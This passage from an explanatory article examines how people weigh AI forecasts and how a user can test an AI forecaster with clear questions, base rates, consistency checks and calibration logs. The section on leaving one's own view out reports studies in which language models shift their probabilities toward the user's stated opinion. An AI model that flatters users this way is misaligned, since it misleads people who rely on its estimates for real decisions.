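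A person may also improve a decision without improving the forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study of bakeries that used AI to predict the next day's sales, and concludes from it that the most accurate forecast doesn't necessarily bring the best business results.

An assistant that remembers its user may affect her forecasts differently from one that doesn't, especially if it tends to agree with her. Michael Thaler and Ze Wang have run an experiment on this with 1,000 Americans, described on the Social Science Prediction Platform. Participants first told an AI interviewer what they thought of Donald Trump's economic and trade policies. They then predicted whether his approval ratings on those topics would rise or fall. Some had no AI help, some could use an assistant that had access to their interview, and the rest could use one that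 didn't. The results weren't out when the platform opened a survey for other people to predict them. The survey is open until 14 November 2026.

### Believing a prediction about oneself

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues had 238 people fill in astrology and personality questionnaires and play an investment game. The participants then read invented predictions about how they would invest, supposedly based on astrology, personality psychology or AI, and rated each on a seven-point scale.

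Participants rated the AI's predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones, and about as valid as those based on personality. Whether a prediction was favourable mattered more. Half the participants received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones, and the unfavourable ones were rated 1.19 points less valid, whatever their source. The man who hears that he has a 90% chance of quitting his accounting course may therefore doubt it mainly because it is unwelcome.

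People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's, and the study found no evidence that an analytical thinking style made a difference. Lee and colleagues describe belief in AI predictions as a "rational superstition". But some people may give high ratings to everything, which would produce the same correlation. It was also reasonable to think an AI could learn something about a person's investing from a game about investing, even though these predictions were made up.

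### Two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing a small prize. Before you choose, a predictor puts a large prize in the closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to take both. Since the contents are already fixed when you choose, taking both boxes always gets you the small prize on top of whatever is in the closed box. But if the predictor is good, people who take only the closed box usually leave with more.

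*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) explains that the order of events matters because, if people think before the predictor sets up the boxes, their thoughts might influence its prediction.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave 1,305 people Newcomb's problem. In the main experiments, the open box held $1 and the closed box held $3 or nothing. Participants read, falsely, that an AI had already predicted their choice. They were not told how accurate the AI was.

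In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took only the closed box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel supposedly decided what was in it. In the second, with 601 people, 42–45% did so with an AI and 15% with a random process. Chatting with the AI first made no significant difference.

Naito and Shirado don't call the people who gave up the dollar irrational, because someone may treat her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. By that reasoning, if the AI is right with probability *q*, the closed box alone is worth 3*q* dollars on average and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *q*), so taking one box is better only if *q* is above two thirds. Participants in the second experiment thought the AI was right about 62% of the time, which would make one box worth $1.86 and both worth $2.14. Those who took one box didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took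 both did.

The effect also occurs with human predictors. Another 303 people read stories with the same structure, about a job interview, a coupon for mobile data and an application for freelance work. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 11% of cases when there was no predictor, 27% when the predictor was an AI and 37% when it was a human expert.

In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw the results after each one. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so the closed box was always empty. In the fifth round, 31% of this group still took only the closed box, about twice the share in the earlier experiment's random condition. This contrasts with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that mistakes drive people away from an algorithm, although many participants stopped taking the closed box alone over the five rounds.

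Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. But a person who keeps finding a box empty has a good reason to take the other one too, whoever filled it. Accuracy may have risen only because people learned from the money, though somebody who saw only the AI's record could easily mistake the rise for growing skill.

### What people lose by not forecasting

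People who rely on an AI's forecast may miss out on thinking the subject through, even if the forecast is accurate. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) compares this to having a language model write an essay, which may be excellent but leaves the person who asked for it without having done the thinking. A good planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers work through possible futures together, which they don't have to do when an AI gives them a number.

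Harford urges caution about handing forecasting over to machines entirely. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He thinks this is because good forecasting requires people to keep an open mind, see things as others do and be willing to admit mistakes.

In Ming's pilot, the nine people who did best with AI scored higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives. Harford thinks forecasting encourages much the same habits. If he is right, people who stop making their own forecasts could become worse at using AI forecasts, though nobody has tested this.

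However, few people enter forecasting tournaments, so most users of an AI forecaster aren't giving up that experience. Many would otherwise have had no careful forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. People have also relied on forecasts for decades, without obvious harm, for questions such as whether it will rain tomorrow.

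An AI can also support the kind of discussion Harford values. The Hindustan Times notes that AI forecasters can state their reasoning, which helps persuade decision-makers. Telling the Future's forecaster adds that people making a decision need to know why something is likely and what would change its chances. Asking human forecasters about every alternative is often too slow and expensive, but an AI can answer such questions quickly. A city council could ask about ten versions of its metro plan in an afternoon and spend the meeting arguing about the answers, though councillors could also skip the argument and just cite the highest number.

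Developers could build an assistant that makes its users do the thinking, but people may not want one. Ming gave 30 other participants a model that asked questions and never gave answers. The share who reasoned back and forth with the model was 30%, compared with 21% among participants who had ordinary models. But those who would probably have copied an answer did no better than people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction at one or two out of ten.

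## How can a user test an AI forecaster and ask it better questions?

Suppose a man with a steady job has an offer from a start-up that may run out of money within two years. He expects that moving would leave him £20,000 better off by January 2035 if the start-up survives and £40,000 worse off if it fails. He would break even on average if the chance of failure were one in three, so he needs to know whether it is higher or lower than that. Careful questions can get him a more useful forecast from his assistant and expose some of its mistakes before anyone knows the outcome.

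### Turning a worry into a question

"Is this company safe?" has no answer that anyone could check. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a customer guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the similar example of whether Waymo will expand to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which could come months apart.

For the start-up, "fail" could mean bankruptcy, large job cuts or a sale to a bigger company, though a sale might make the man's job safer. If the chance of bankruptcy is 20% and the chance of either bankruptcy or large job cuts is 40%, an assistant could reasonably give either figure in reply to a vague question, and he would make opposite decisions. He could ask instead:

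*Will the company enter insolvency proceedings, or make at least a quarter of its staff redundant, before 1 January 2035?*

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the *clairvoyance test*, which they credit to Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could see the future and say definitively how it resolves. "Is this company safe?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "safe" means.

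Even a question with a number and a date can fail this test. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would sell a cultured-meat dish for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute.

### Base rates, evidence and options

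The man should ask for a base rate, meaning how often similar start-ups have failed within two years. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 ways of asking four models the same 100 questions. Asking for a base rate first improved the average Brier score by 0.011, which could easily be luck. Asking the models to use Bayesian reasoning, a method of updating probabilities on evidence, worsened it by 0.030. This may be because it made them bolder. Their forecasts were then an average of 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for a plain request.

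These were models from 2024, so today's may react differently, but the results give little reason to search for a special phrase. A base rate is still useful because the man can check it. If the assistant says that 35 of 100 similar start-ups failed, he can ask which ones it counted and whether they had as much money in the bank.

He should also ask what evidence would change the answer most. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would most change forecasts about the risks of AI. Suppose the assistant gives the start-up a 60% chance of raising new money by June 2033. It puts the chance of failure at 20% if the start-up raises the money and 70% if it doesn't. A change of chief executive would move the forecast by only two points. He should therefore ask his interviewer about the money,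 and if the company will hold the offer open until June, he can wait and base his decision on the result.

A forecast for the start-up covers only one of his options, and his present employer might cut jobs too. He could ask how likely he is to have work in his field on 1 January 2035 if he moves, and how likely if he stays. He should say that he wants to know how the move itself would change his chances, since people who join start-ups may be better than he is at finding new jobs. He probably won't find a market price to compare with the answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they must refund everyone's money if the condition isn't met.

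### Leaving your own view out

If the man writes that he is excited about the offer, the assistant may lower its estimate of the risk to please him. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by asking models for probabilities when the prompt contained no opinion, when it said that somebody expected a certain outcome, and when it said that the user expected it. The models changed their probabilities more when the opinion was the user's, which suggests that they weren't only treating it as evidence. Only one of the three tasks, forecasting how a conversation would end, involved prediction. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which models also gave in more to opinions stated in the first person.

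The man should therefore leave out his hopes and fears but include any relevant facts, such as how many months of cash the company says it has left. To see whether the wording matters, he can reword the question and ask again in a new chat, with the assistant's memory of him switched off. He could copy the three wordings in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), which give the probability of a positive outcome, the chance of a particular success, or the chance that the success won't happen. If the assistant recommends the job when he mentions a 65% chance of success but advises against it when he mentions a 35% chance of failure, he shouldn't rely on either recommendation.

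Revealing a preference may do less harm than this suggests. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, some after chatting with an AI that knew which way they were leaning. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet on average the chat moved people away from their leaning, apparently because the AI also told them things they hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat made them slightly more accurate. But the man wants to compare the AI's estimate with 33%, and even a small shift towards his hopes could put the estimate on the wrong side of that figure.

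### Checking the answers against each other

A user can find some mistakes before the outcome is known by checking whether the probabilities are consistent. The chance that the start-up fails before January 2035 can't be lower than the chance that it fails before January 2034. The chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%.

Suppose the man asks in one chat whether the company will fail, as his question defines failure, and the assistant says 40%. In another chat he asks whether the company will reach January 2035 without failing, and the assistant says 70%, which implies a 30% chance of failure. At least one answer must be wrong by five points or more. The conflict matters because he should take the job at 30% and refuse it at 40%. He needs separate chats because an assistant that can see its first answer can subtract it from 100% to get the second.

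*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores such conflicts by how much money a trader could make from them. If the assistant had to trade at its own probabilities, it would pay 40p for a contract worth £1 if the start-up fails, and 70p for one worth £1 if it lasts. A trader could sell it both for £1.10, owe exactly £1 whatever happened, and keep the other 10p.

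In Paleka and colleagues' version, the prices move as the trader buys and sells, which makes the guaranteed profit smaller. If the forecaster gives an event the probability *p* and its opposite *q*, the profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The score is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 40% and 70% it is 0.011. A pair fails if it scores 0.01 or more, and 0.01 is about the score for 50% and 60%. The score is stricter near 0% and 100%, so 89% and 1%, which also miss the correct total by ten points, score 0.057.

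By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite when tested on questions from forecasting sites. It failed 27% of the checks in which one event implies another, as with the two deadlines. Newer models do better on some checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never gave two events together a higher chance than one of them alone. But on questions where a larger dose of something should make an effect more likely, it gave the effect a lower chance in 29% of its answers.

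### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but how strongly the two are related depends a lot on the consistency check. For a range of models, Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation between inconsistency and Brier scores, using questions from forecasting sites and others written from news articles.

| Measure compared with the Brier score | Forecasting sites | News articles |
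|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors in a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The easiest check is therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy. The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy much better. If the start-up has a 60% chance of raising money and an 80% chance of lasting if it does, the chance that it does both must be 48%. All ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam did, so part of the correlation is probably due to stronger models doing everything better.

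In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) also found that the more consistent of 15 models forecast share prices more accurately. But accuracy varied much less than consistency. The guaranteed profit from betting against the models ranged from about 0.2p to 20p per £1 staked, while their Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216.

One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, became less consistent across related questions when the prompt included notes that should have made no difference. Mentioning having had coffee or a phone battery at 70% reduced its consistency, and reporting a gut feeling of about 70% reduced it much more. Repeating a question wouldn't have revealed the problem, because 95% of the model's answers were identical all five times. Its answers became almost perfectly consistent when it got all 14 related questions at once. A user can therefore test an assistant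 by asking related questions separately, then ask them together to get figures that agree with each other.

The man can also compare the assistant's direct forecast with one he calculates from its other answers. With the figures for the new funding, the chance of failure should be

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this check on seven current models, using invented records for which he could work out the right answers. The direct and calculated figures differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by more for the others. When the two figures were far apart, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they nearly agreed.

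A gap is therefore a good warning, but it doesn't show which figure to use. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's figures conflicted, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was closer on average. Rewording the question and averaging the answers would help with a model such as GLM 5.3, whose inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, but Gemini's inconsistencies remained no matter how Potash phrased the question.

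### What to do when the answers conflict

The man could average the 30% and 40% answers, but this might make a correct one wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. Moving both to 45% makes them consistent. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but it moves the first forecast away from the correct answer if they are 40% and 30%.

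Yuan and colleagues used the reasons behind the forecasts to decide which to change. Their system wrote several related questions for each original one, and a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search answered them all separately. They then trained a smaller model to read the whole set of answers and reasons and revise the probabilities. On 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, this cut the measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. They compared it with simpler methods:

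| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained model with the reasons | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% |
| Trained model without the reasons | −2.7% |
| Untrained model | +4.0% |

The untrained model's answers were perfectly consistent but less accurate than the originals. So the man would do better to compare the reasons for the two forecasts himself than to just tell his assistant to make its answers agree. If the 30% forecast relies on a government grant that the 40% forecast doesn't mention, he can find out whether the company has it.

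Failing a consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but answers that pass can all be badly wrong too. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question will pass the check on an event and its opposite. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone certain that every share price would rise by exactly 150% would also be perfectly consistent. If the man's assistant has confused the start-up with a healthier company of the same name, all its answers may still fit together.

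If he can't settle the conflict, he may be able to change the offer so that both estimates lead to the same decision. Suppose he negotiates a £10,000 signing bonus that he keeps even if the company fails. He then gains £30,000 if the company lasts and loses £30,000 if it fails, so he breaks even at a 50% chance of failure. He should accept the job whether that chance is 30% or 40%.

### Keeping a log

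A user can check an assistant's calibration by keeping a log of its forecasts and comparing them with the outcomes. Each entry should include the exact question, the date, the assistant's version, its forecast and what happened. It should also include the user's own forecast, written down before asking the assistant.

Luck makes a short log hard to interpret. If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance, the number that happen has a standard deviation of

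√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 4.6.

About 95% of the time, the total will be between 61 and 79, within two standard deviations of 70, so a user who counts 63 can't conclude that the assistant is overconfident.

A user needs about 170 forecasts near 70% to tell whether such events really happen 70% of the time or only 60%. He should expect about 119 of the events to happen if the assistant is right, and about 102 if the true chance is 60%. If he distrusts the assistant when 107 or fewer happen, he has about a 3% chance of wrongly distrusting a calibrated one and about an 80% chance of catching one whose 70% really means 60%. If he asks one question a week and a fifth of the answers are close to 70%, he will need about 16 years to collect 170 of them.

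Finding out whether the assistant forecasts better than he does can take just as long. If he says 50% whenever the assistant correctly says 70%, he needs about 165 such questions for an equally reliable answer. He could fill the log faster with questions about next week's share prices, but he would learn little from them about how well the assistant forecasts the fate of start-ups.

A user can still detect gross overconfidence from a short log. If an assistant gives ten independent events a 99% chance each and two don't happen, either it is badly calibrated or an event with a 0.4% probability has occurred. To detect smaller calibration errors, most users have to rely on published records, preferably for the same system and kind of question.

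### How much weight for which question?

The question about the start-up only partly resembles those that researchers have tested. Whether it survives is a yes-or-no question, but two years is longer than most live tests cover, and there may be little public information about the company. The man should start from the assistant's forecast, because he has probably never counted how many start-ups fail. But he should also tell it what he learned at the interview, and be ready to end up with a very different estimate from its first one.

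On some other kinds of question, AI forecasters' record is a reason for caution. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that leading models were overconfident and did little better than chance at judging which scientific advances would prove feasible. When asked for dates, the models consistently predicted that advances would come later than they did.

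The weights below are rough judgements based on the evidence so far, except for the one on busy markets. That one comes from Alur and colleagues, who calculated that the best combination of their AIA Forecaster and market prices gave the AI about a third of the weight.

| Kind of question | Record of AI forecasts | Can the forecast affect the event? | What the user may know that the AI doesn't | Weight for the AI |
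|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public event within months | Best systems match expert forecasters | Rarely | Usually nothing | Most |
| The same, with a busy market | No clear lead over the price | Rarely | Usually nothing | About a third, with the rest on the price |
| Whether one company survives | Hardly any | Not if only a few people ask | What its staff have said | A starting point, to update with those facts |
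| The user's own choices | Weak, and mostly from older statistical models | Yes | Plans and habits | A base rate for similar people |
| What a decision would change | Poor in strategy games, little tested elsewhere | Yes, if the people deciding read it | Local circumstances | Some on the direction, little on the size |
| Scientific advances and AI progress | Poor, and often too slow | Rarely | Unpublished work, for specialists | Little |
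| Events decades away | Almost none | Sometimes | Usually nothing | Little beyond the base rate |
| Bank runs and other panics | Hardly any | Yes, if many people hear it | Whether others got the same answer | Little as a probability, more as a warning |
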